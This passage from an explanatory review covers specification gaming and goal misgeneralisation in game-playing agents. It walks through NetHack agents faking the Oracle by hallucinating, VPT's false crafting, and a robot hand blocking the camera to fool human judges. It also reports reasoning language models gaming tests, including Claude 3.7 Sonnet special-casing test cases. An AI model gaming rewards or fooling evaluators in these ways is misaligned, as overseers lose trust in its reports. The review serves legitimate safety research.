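This division was essential. Without it, the reward led agents to pursue armour and weapons that they could not use with their limited set of actions, and they got stuck in endless loops. The language model's advice to pursue these items was reasonable only for a normal player.

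Finally, the agent trains with PPO on Motif's reward, either alone or added to a reward from the game. The language model is no longer needed at this stage, and the much smaller reward model can score messages quickly enough for billions of steps.

### Beating the score without seeing it

Agents trained only on Motif's reward achieved higher NetHack scores than agents trained on the score itself. Adding the two rewards together worked better still. RND and two other novelty methods, including NovelD, did not significantly improve on the score alone.

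The score still influenced Motif, because the recorded games came from an agent trained to maximise it and the standard prompt included an instruction to favour a high score. Klissarov and colleagues tested both influences. When they removed all hints about good play from the prompt, agents still performed well, though less well than before. Agents also did almost as well as before when the researchers removed every pair that included a screen from a game scoring over 700. The advantage disappeared only when they lowered the limit to 400, which also left far fewer pairs to learn from.

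Motif helped most when the game's reward was sparse. In two tasks, the agent received a reward only for reaching the third or fourth floor of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone or with RND added never succeeded, while agents trained with Motif made considerable progress. On an easier task that ended at the second floor, RND eventually did better than Motif.

The different rewards also produced different styles of play.

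| Reward | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Game score | Rushes down the dungeon for points and gold, and meets dangerous monsters before it is ready |
| Motif's reward | Fights more monsters, gains experience and survives longer |
| Both | Learns to fight well, then goes deeper and collects more gold and points, at the cost of a shorter life |

A NetHack player starts with a small dog or cat, which helps by fighting monsters. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the player to kill for points. Agents trained on the score killed the pet in 99% of games, compared with 33% for agents trained with Motif's reward, although the second figure varied a lot between training runs. The language model rated messages about hurting the pet among the worst, as most players probably would.

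Motif's advantage comes partly from giving rewards early. It rewards the agent for opening a door that may lead to a room with gold, whereas a reward for the gold comes only after the agent has crossed the room and picked it up. Potential-based shaping can also reward early steps, but it later subtracts the points it gave. Motif never does, so it may change which policy is best.

The language model's reasoning was sometimes flawed. It rated a message about a staircase leading up above one about solid stone, on the grounds that the staircase might let the player go deeper. It also tended to rate longer messages higher. Larger models produced better rewards. Agents reached the third floor more often with rewards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with those from either of two smaller versions.

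A designer can change Motif's reward by editing the prompt. When Klissarov and colleagues prompted for agents that collect gold, the agents collected 106% more of it than with a neutral prompt. A prompt for combat increased kills by 150%, and a prompt for going down the dungeon increased descents by 17%. The combat prompt also raised the value of attacking the pet, because it didn't exclude the pet and the reward matched its wording too literally.

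### How an agent hallucinated the Oracle

The Oracle is a character found between the fifth and ninth floors of NetHack. In one standard task, an agent receives 50 points for standing next to the Oracle and nothing otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human play. With Motif's reward added to the 50 points, agents completed the task in about 30% of runs, according to the 2023 version of the paper. Dharna and colleagues report 40%, citing the 2024 conference version.

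The researchers watched the successful agents and found that they almost never left the first floor. Instead, the agents had learned to make another monster look like the Oracle. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees each monster as a randomly chosen character, and its appearance keeps changing. The agents then stood next to a monster without attacking it until it looked like the Oracle. They received the 50 points because the program checked only the symbol on the screen.

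Pierluca D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead authors, describes the case in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. Wireheading means obtaining a reward by interfering with the senses or signals that measure it. A NetHack player objected in the comments that the trick should rarely work, because the game has about 385 types of monster. An agent would have to stand beside a monster for about 137 turns to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and few beginners would survive that.

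One of the lead authors then looked more closely and found that pressing Enter changes the hallucination without using up a turn. The agent could stand next to a monster and press the key repeatedly without giving it a chance to attack.

The agent found the trick by trial and error; the language model had only compared messages and did not suggest it. The agent needed both rewards to find it. Agents trained on the Oracle reward alone never did, probably because they lacked the skill to survive and kill the mold. Those trained on Motif's reward alone could survive but had no reason to look for the Oracle.

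Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards each produce acceptable behaviour alone but unwanted behaviour when added together. The name is a useful warning, but readers may take it to mean that both rewards were sound. The Oracle reward was flawed from the start, and the agents trained on it alone behaved acceptably because they were too weak to exploit the flaw. Any other method that made them equally capable might have exposed it. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar lesson, that better exploration methods can find loopholes that weaker ones missed.

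A small change to the prompt removed the behaviour. The new prompt had almost the same meaning, but it called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which one showed improvement towards the goal, and asked the language model to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained with the resulting reward learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The same change made no noticeable difference to agents trained on the score.

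This would be hard to predict from the two prompts. Rewording the prompt changed some of the language model's preferences, which changed the reward, and training then settled on a different solution. A designer who used the second prompt first would have seen no problem, even though the check was still faulty.

Correcting the check is a more reliable solution. In another experiment, the researchers counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents with the combined reward still sometimes found the Oracle, but less often. They had therefore learned enough from Motif to do the intended task, even though hallucinating was an easier way to get the points.

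### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a large collection of messages before training starts, and an agent that cannot yet play may not produce a useful one. Klissarov and colleagues collected theirs with an agent that had already trained on the score for a billion steps, which might not be possible in a game without a helpful score.

Zheng and colleagues removed this requirement with ONI, a system that learns its reward while the agent plays. ONI sends some of the new messages to a language model on another computer. The agent keeps playing, because waiting for an answer at every step would make training far too slow. In about 20 hours, the agent took 2 billion steps and the language model labelled about 810,000 messages. That is only 0.04% of what the agent saw, but NetHack repeats many of its messages.

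The researchers compared three ways to use the answers. The simplest stores each message with a label of "helpful" or "unhelpful" and gives a reward whenever a helpful message appears again. The second trains a network to predict the label, so it can also label messages the language model has not seen. The third learns from comparisons, as Motif does.

The second version matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth floors, but not on the Oracle task. Its lower success there is hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues kept the version of the task that an agent can complete by hallucinating. The simple list did nearly as well as the network, but when the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, the list performed much worse and the network did not. The comparisons brought no clear benefit, perhaps because all the tasks take place early in the game, where messages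 vary little.

ONI also used a language model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than Motif's. When Zheng and colleagues repeated Motif's experiments with the newer Llama 3.1, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions gave similar results on the score and Oracle tasks. With Llama 2, the largest model had been clearly better at the Oracle task. Newer small models may therefore be good enough for simple judgements like these.

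### Rewards from video, code and descriptions of skills

NetHack describes events in text, while Minecraft mostly shows them as images. Fan and colleagues, who created the MineDojo tasks, also built MineCLIP, a model that measures how well a short video matches a written description. If the task is to shear a sheep, the agent receives a higher reward when its recent view looks like videos of people shearing sheep. With this reward, agents learned some tasks without a hand-written dense reward.

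An agent holding shears and looking at a sheep may match the description of a shearing task quite well before it has made any progress. CLIP4MC's developers argued that ordinary video-text similarity is therefore too coarse for training agents. They trained CLIP4MC, a later model of the same kind, to account for the degree of task completion, so that its reward would better distinguish the beginning of a task from the end.

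Zheng and colleagues found a related weakness in a text-based reward that compares the words in a game message with those in a goal. The reward worked well on the standard NetHack tasks, but when they used it to train one agent to collect gold without killing monsters and another to kill monsters without collecting gold, the two behaved almost identically. This happened because the reward did not account for word order and the two goals used nearly the same words. ONI, which uses a language model to interpret the goal, produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another that concentrated on fighting.

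Similarity can also be slow to calculate. When the researchers replaced the simple word comparison with a network that represents whole sentences, training slowed from about 28,000 steps per second to 1,400. At that speed, a run of 2 billion steps would take more than two weeks instead of less than a day.

A language model can also write the reward as a program. In Auto MC-Reward, which does this for Minecraft, the language model receives a description of the task and writes code that calculates a reward from the state of the game. After an agent has trained on this reward, the language model receives statistics about the results and revises the code. Such a program is fast, and a person can read it to look for mistakes. But Zheng and colleagues note that it needs the state of the game in a form that code can use, such as a list of items or the distance to a tree. A short program that recognises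 a haunted house in a picture is much harder to write.

*MaestroMotif* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It starts with written descriptions of NetHack skills and uses a language model's feedback to create a reward for each one. The agent learns the skills by reinforcement learning, and the language model writes code to combine them. The system outperformed earlier approaches on a set of complex NetHack tasks. Because each skill has its own reward, the designer can reorder the skills without retraining them, provided the agent can use them in the new situations.

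Dreamer 4 learns from recordings to recognise completed tasks, so it does not need a written description or a program for each reward. The coding agents that wrote programs for Craftax and StarCraft do not need a reward at every step. They still need a measure of success, such as the share of games that reach the last floor, and a mistake in that measure could mislead them too.

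## How specification gaming arises

Specification gaming usually develops in four steps. First, the proxy reward differs from what the designer wants in some situation. Second, the agent reaches that situation while exploring. Third, an unintended behaviour earns reward there sooner or more reliably than the intended one. Fourth, training makes that behaviour more common, as it does with any rewarded behaviour. A flaw can go unnoticed for years if agents never reach it, as happened with the hallucination trick in NetHack.

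### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a game simple enough to follow step by step. A robot moves around a floor of 25 cells, with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry patches to the bin one at a time or cover a patch with a rug. A basic sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot's reward depends on this count. Osei separately measured how much dirt reached the bin, but never gave the robot this number.

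Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and the other carried it to the bin. Their average sensor readings were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9, but the first put no dirt in the bin and the second put in 3.6 patches on average.

Osei then trained an agent on a single layout. Covering a patch takes one action, so an agent acting at random soon discovers it. To dispose of a patch, the agent must walk to it, pick it up, walk to the bin and drop it. The sensor reading rises when the agent picks up the dirt but not when it drops the dirt in the bin, so the reading gives the agent little reason to go to the bin. After 500 training runs, the agent covered two patches, put nothing in the bin and still reached a sensor reading of 23.

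### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the game

Dharna and colleagues divide cases of specification gaming by where the flaw lies. The reward may be wrong, as in CoastRunners, where the boat earned points within the normal rules of the game. Or the reward may describe the right outcome, but a bug or missing rule lets the agent reach it in an unintended way.

Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft II benchmark, gave an example of a flawed game. In early experiments without shaping rewards, the agents' rewards kept rising, and the researchers thought the teams were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite well for them.

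Agents found several flaws in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over the hiders' defences, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls.

Agents can also exploit errors in a learned model, a neural network that imitates a game. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained entirely inside a learned model of the shooting game Doom. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing, which worked only because the model was inaccurate. Dreamer 4 also trains inside a learned model, so its results in the real Minecraft are important evidence that it learned more than how to exploit the model's errors.

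This classification helps researchers decide what to repair, but some cases fit both categories. The StarCraft researchers changed the game's boundary rules. If they had instead penalised agents for handing over control, Dharna and colleagues would have counted the same behaviour as a flaw in the reward.

### VPT's false crafting

Minecraft's recipe book helps players craft items. Dharna and colleagues report that if a player clicks an item in the book and closes the inventory before the ingredients reach the crafting grid, the item can appear in the inventory anyway. The game doesn't record it as crafted, and the player can't use it. VPT's reward still counted it as obtained, so an agent could earn the point for a crafting table without making one.

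An agent pressing random keys would rarely get this far, but VPT had learned to use the crafting menus from videos of people playing. In those menus it could find the trick, which earned the same point as real crafting without using up materials. If faking a table saved five seconds, or 100 actions, VPT's discount factor would make the reward for a real table worth about 10% less than the reward for a fake one.

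A real table is worth much more in the long run because an agent needs one to make tools, but an agent that had hardly ever made a pickaxe had not learned this. Training therefore reinforced the trick of making a fake table.

The early-game model avoided the trap. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers believe its extra training on the first minutes of human play gave it a stronger habit of real crafting. A model with this habit sometimes goes on to make a pickaxe, and the rewards that follow raise the estimated value of a real table. If it later rediscovers the trick, it gains a point quickly but ends the run with a much lower total, which discourages the trick.

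In 2022, Baker and colleagues said the weaker model failed because it did not smelt iron once it had a furnace and iron ore. In the 2026 account, false crafting is the main reason the model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, and making one requires a real crafting table.

The agent may have made real tables in some runs and fake furnaces in others. A fake furnace would earn the furnace reward but could not smelt anything, which would look like the failure described in 2022. This is a guess, and testing it would require data on how often the agent used the trick. Jeff Clune worked on both papers, so the later account is at least partly first-hand, although it appeared four years after the experiment.

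The trick depends on both kinds of flaw. Fixing the recipe book would have prevented it, and so would rewarding the agent only when the game recorded an item as crafted, instead of when the item appeared in the inventory.

### Staying upstairs and rushing down in NetHack

In 2021, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference held a contest to build an agent that could win NetHack. The organisers ranked entries by games won, then by median score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early floors, killing monsters repeatedly instead of progressing towards the amulet.

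Not all of these behaviors were learned. The top three entries were hand-written programs, and the best entry with a neural network combined a learned fighting skill with hand-written rules for exploring. Hambro and colleagues describe an "intentional restriction" to the upper floors and note that some entries ended a game early once they had reached a certain score. In these cases, the contestants themselves probably adapted their agents to the ranking.

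Ranking agents by their median score encouraged caution. Suppose one agent stays on the upper floors and always scores 1,000, while another goes deeper and scores 500 in six games out of ten and 10,000 in the other four. The second agent has a higher average, 4,300, but ranks lower because its median is 500. Each agent in the contest played a range of starting characters, from sturdy Valkyries to feeble Tourists. About one in 20 of the winner's Valkyries scored over 30,000, but a few games like these hardly affect a median. The winner's median was 5,300, compared with an average of almost 7 million for human games that end in victory.

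Agents that stayed upstairs could also run out of food because they didn't explore. Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths of characters that had fainted from hunger. But a short stay can be sensible. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winning program, AutoAscend, stayed on the first floor until its character reached experience level 8, then descended quickly.

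Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on the game's score, and the agents rushed downstairs because new floors and gold earned them points. Training increases the average return, not the median, so a risky descent can be worthwhile if it sometimes earns many points. Discounting also favours the immediate points for a new floor over points earned later by building up a character.

The choice of character may matter too. The standard score task uses one fixed character, while the contest included weak ones. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software that researchers use to train agents in the game, agents playing a monk averaged 748 points and reached the fifth floor or deeper on average, while those playing a tourist averaged 11 points. A designer might conclude that the score encourages recklessness after seeing only the monks, or timidity after watching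 the contest. The contest differs from Klissarov and colleagues' experiments in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

The 2020 paper had already questioned whether rewarding the score would be enough to train an agent to win. After the contest, Hambro and colleagues suggested ranking future entries by intermediate achievements in the game.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

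Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer to the question of which proxies an agent can game. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average return. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ increases the average return under the proxy reward but decreases it under the true reward.

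Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy reward is hackable if one behavior can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

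The second proxy stops being safe if the robot can clean rooms with some probability:

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although the second is much better. Policies trained with PPO also choose actions probabilistically, so this case applies to many agents in open-world games.

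Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same return, in which case the agent learns nothing from it. Adding a potential-based term to the true reward, as Ng and colleagues did, is safe because it preserves the ranking. Leaving out a detail that affects the true reward is generally unsafe.

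A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each situation. Each reward is weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. By changing its action probabilities slightly, an agent can shift these frequencies in almost any direction the game allows. Unless the specified reward and the intended reward agree on every such shift, some shift raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

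Training can still go well with a proxy that fails this strict standard. The two policies might both be so poor that no trained agent would use them, or the harm might be tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and they prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist if an agent can choose only from a finite set of policies.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which starts from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human play. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward when the agent follows this policy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy that scores highest on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A boat that circles forever would count as hacking if the reference boat usually finishes the race, but one that finishes a little late because it hit extra targets might not.

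*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable. But the guarantee is only as useful as the reference policy. If the reference policy never finds a diamond, an agent that never finds one can still satisfy the guarantee.

### Whether more capable agents game more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each flawed reward and measured the true reward separately. Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less of the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

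In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten journeys, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Stopping the car raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but its passengers never arrived. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this behaviour.

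Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. The results suggest that five out of nine may be an underestimate. In Riverraid, for example, one reward gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger networks trained on this reward did not lower the true reward, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

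A second Riverraid reward held up better. It encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true aim was a high game score. Larger networks shot less but flew so well that they passed more checkpoints, which raised the score. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start, where it could survive without shooting.)

Greater capability therefore helps an agent both find loopholes and do the task. Which behaviour it learns depends on which earns more of the proxy reward. Circling in the lagoon earned the CoastRunners boat more than finishing the race, so a better agent would have no reason to stop. Real crafting earned VPT's agent far more than false crafting over a full run, so the stronger starting model was safer. The weaker model was competent enough to find false crafting but not to discover that real crafting earned more.

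Results from recent language models partly support Pan and colleagues. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight kinds of task in which they could score well by doing something unintended. In one task, a model had to summarise several articles, but one article's file was empty. The automatic test checked only the format of the answers, so a model could pass by inventing a summary.

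To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained version gamed the tasks more often in every pair, with increases between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled on programming tasks and rose by 43% on the others. The increase may have been larger on programming tasks because training included many programming problems. Some of the difference between trained and untrained models reflects ability, since the untrained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to game it.

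Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. All six models they tested gamed the tasks more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

Differences between developers also count against a simple link between capability and specification gaming. Among the frontier models tested, most of them from 2025, Grok 4 gamed the tasks most often and the two Claude models least. Claude Opus 4 was a capable model, so how a developer trains a model seems to matter as well as how capable it is. The study also cites Anthropic's explanation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had sometimes written code that handled only the specific test cases at least partly because training had rewarded it.

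### Detecting and repairing a faulty reward

Reward rises whether or not an agent is gaming it, so a rising reward alone does not reveal gaming. A separate measure of the real aim can detect it, as Osei's count of dirt in the bin did, but designers need to keep checking that measure during training. Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

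The measure must also be one on which the agent can make some progress. Counting victories was no help in the NetHack contest because no agent won. Recording the deepest floor reached would have shown which agents stayed on the upper floors, though it would have overrated those that rushed down. An agent is less likely to do well by accident on several such measures than on one.

Pan and colleagues suggest another check for when the true reward is hard to measure. A designer starts with a policy known to behave acceptably and looks for new policies that act very differently from it. This could catch an abrupt change like the stopped car, but it might also flag a policy that is better than the original.

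Watching an agent play can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. This is how researchers found the StarCraft agents leaving the battlefield and Motif's agents eating a yellow mold. But people can watch only a small sample of its play, and they can easily mistake a fake crafting table in the inventory for a real one.

Once designers find a problem, they can change the reward, fix the game, or both. Osei kept the faulty sensor but added a penalty for each patch the agent covered or was still carrying when time ran out. Half of the data in each training step came from demonstrations of correct cleaning, because the agent was unlikely to discover the longer route by itself. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's performance fell back towards the original agent's.

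The repaired agent covered no dirt and put two of the four patches in the bin. Its sensor reading was 23, the same as before. The agent finished still carrying a patch, which the sensor counted as clean. The repair therefore stopped the agent from hiding dirt, but the sensor still did not fully match the aim.

Osei proves that the penalty measures this gap exactly. Every patch that improves the sensor reading has reached the bin, ended up under a rug or stayed in the robot's hands. If the game ends once the agent commits $K$ violations, the number of patches in the bin is at least the improvement in the reading minus $K$. Osei did not train an agent under this limit. The proof also depends on listing every way to fool the sensor, which is possible on a floor of 25 cells but not in Minecraft.

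In larger games, designers usually have to fix loopholes one at a time, as the hide-and-seek researchers did. Dharna and colleagues advise designers to distrust a new reward even after extensive testing.

### Human judgement in BASALT

For some tasks, any reward that people could write would be too flawed to be worth fixing. BASALT, a Minecraft competition first held in 2021, used four such tasks. Agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, build an animal pen beside a village, and build a house in the village's style.

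The organisers provided no reward from the game. Contestants received recordings of people doing the tasks and could also train their agents with other forms of human feedback. To rank the finished agents, people watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the one that did better. The organisers converted these choices into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results.

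Such comparisons can account for things no one thought to put in a rule. A judge can mark down an agent that builds a good house by tearing up its neighbour's roof, even if no instruction covers roofs. But the ratings are relative, so an agent can win most of its comparisons because the others are worse, without ever building anything a person would call a house. Judges may also disagree about style, or give more weight to how smoothly an agent moves than to what it achieves.

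A video also shows only part of the result. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment, separate from BASALT, in which people judged from a single camera angle whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In Minecraft, a house with no back wall could similarly look finished from the front.

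The robot was trained with people's judgements as its reward, so it had many chances to discover what fooled them. BASALT's final judges saw the agents only after training, so the agents could not adapt to them. Using human judgement throughout training is also expensive, because an agent may take millions of actions. Researchers therefore often train a reward model on people's choices, as Motif does with a language model's choices. The agent can then exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the judges' mistakes.

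## What goals agents learn from their rewards

Two agents can earn the same reward throughout training and still pursue different things afterwards. One might have learned to find diamonds, and the other to dig at the depth where diamonds usually were. A designer can only tell them apart by changing the conditions, such as by moving the diamonds. A practical definition of an agent's *goal* is therefore the outcome it keeps working towards when conditions change.

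*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, and so scores badly on that reward. It differs from specification gaming, in which the agent scores well on a faulty reward.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a two-dimensional game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO on many generated levels. Touching the coin ended the level and earned 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

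The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward at the same moment. The prediction errors were therefore identical, and training favoured neither goal. The agent learned whichever goal was easier for its network to pick up. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one, or that give feedback more often.

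The wide variety of levels did not help, because the coin's position never varied. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often in the tests. An agent that always ran to the end would still have succeeded in about 98% of training levels, but the small gain from paying attention to the coin was enough to change what agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result, in which agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect it wherever it appeared.

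Such an agent probably doesn't have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent's value function gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the end wall permeable. The value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall, which the value function had learned to rate highly.

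Sometimes the rewards in training don't determine which goal is correct. In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This would be a failure if the designer wanted them to seek lines, but the training rewards were equally consistent with seeking yellow objects.

### Keys that became a goal

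In CoinRun, the wrong goal happened to coincide with the right one. Langosco and colleagues also built mazes in which the wrong goal, collecting keys, was a necessary step towards the right one, opening chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, while collecting a key earned nothing. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

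In the test mazes, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

The value function may explain how this happens. Suppose a chest is worth 1 point and is typically 20 steps away when the agent picks up a key. With a discount factor of 0.99, the key raises the agent's expected return by about 0.82, so training reinforces picking it up. This was correct in the training mazes, where every key could open a chest. Surplus keys in the test mazes are worth nothing, but the agent had never seen one in training. The value it had learned for keys therefore acted like a milestone reward with no cap on the number of keys.

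Such a mistake is easier to see in some levels than in others. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a version of the game in which, in most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values opening chests. It collects keys slightly too early but still opens chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours and opens the chests late. A designer who trains and tests only on the first kind of level would probably miss the mistake.

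### Telling a wrong goal from a fixed habit

An agent that fails in a new situation may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may just be repeating moves that no longer work. Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two. Given a record of behaviour $\tau$, they calculate how probable it would be if the program were pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. They compare this with its probability under a range of fixed rules for acting. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward in the new conditions and, on average,

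$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

where "device" stands for the fixed rules. They tried this on a small grid. One program walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, which brought the probability down to 0.07.

The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. It also measures only behaviour, so a program can pass the test without any process that compares plans. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate such a process.

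### Learning to survive in Minecraft

A student team in the Algoverse research programme ran three experiments in Minecraft and described them on the forum LessWrong. All three experiments started from versions of the VPT model.

In one experiment, the team rewarded an agent only for collecting items. Common items such as wood earned 1 point, coal and iron ore earned 5, and rarer materials earned 25. An agent has to stay alive to collect items, so the team expected that it might learn to eat and build shelters without any reward. The agent gathered both common and rare materials, but it did not eat or build shelters and consistently died from hunger or at night.

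This is probably partly because VPT's training had given the agent few habits of eating or sheltering that a reward could reinforce. The delay between eating and its benefit would have made this worse. If the team kept VPT's discount factor of 0.999, the loss from dying ten minutes later would count for only about 0.000006 of what it would if the agent died now, so preventing that death would add almost nothing to the value of eating now.

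In another experiment, the team rewarded exploration and survival directly:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Staying alive | 0.0002 per step |
| Entering an unexplored area of 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
| Finding a new type of landscape | 100 |
| Taking damage | −2 for each point of damage |
| Dying | −300 |

This agent learned to explore, to keep away from monsters, deep water and long falls, and to behave differently at night. The reward for staying alive can hardly explain this, because at 20 steps a second it would take almost seven hours to equal the reward for one new landscape. The penalties for damage and death were much larger, and damage comes soon after the mistake that caused it.

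The team also started 70% of these runs at night. Agents die more often at night and then restart, so with daytime starts they would have had much less practice in the dark. The item-collecting agent had the ordinary day-night cycle, so the two experiments differ in more than their rewards.

The team reports that the survival agent moved around and avoided monsters much better than the model it started from, but the team had no time to check exhaustively for unintended goals. The results are decent evidence that direct rewards changed the agent's behaviour, but much weaker evidence about whether it had learned to value survival or only to avoid a few familiar dangers.

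In the remaining experiment, the team tried to teach the agent to make an iron sword in five stages, each with rewards for different materials. VPT's agents could already obtain most of these materials, but the agent in this experiment made no meaningful progress. Depending on the settings, it either kept its old behaviour or got worse and wandered at random.

The team suggests that the model contained a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned process that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, and that the agent resisted the new rewards because it was still pursuing the objective it had acquired from imitating people. But learned behaviour can persist without a mesa-optimiser, and the team had added a penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour. The team also describes training each stage for 10,000 game updates in each of ten copies running at once. If that was all the practice the agent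 got, it had less than an hour and a half per stage, compared with 27 years for the best VPT agent.

The rewards may have contributed too. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 points for dying. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that expects to find nothing useful loses a discounted total of 100 points by living indefinitely. If death ends the run, it loses less by dying at once. This undercuts the team's claim that the agent had no incentive to do anything but the task.

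A behavioural prior that was hard to shift, little practice and a questionable reward together explain everything the team observed. Evidence for a mesa-optimiser would have to be different, such as the agent finding an unfamiliar route to its old objective after the researchers blocked the usual one. Random wandering is evidence against one.

### Do delayed rewards produce planners?

The team hoped that an agent would learn to survive in order to collect items. This is one instance of a broader claim that rewards arriving long after the actions that earned them produce agents that plan ahead and seek useful means, such as tools, resources or control over their surroundings, while immediate rewards produce short-sighted habits.

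Suppose an agent can take 1 point now, or spend 50 steps gathering supplies that bring it 3 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 3 points are worth about 1.8 now, so the agent should gather supplies. At 0.95 they are worth 0.23, so it should take the single point. With a discount factor of zero, no preparation is worthwhile. Supplies help with many different goals, so an agent with a long horizon has a reason to collect them under almost any reward.

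Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable system with the wrong goal might seek power or deceive its operators, because both would help it achieve that goal.

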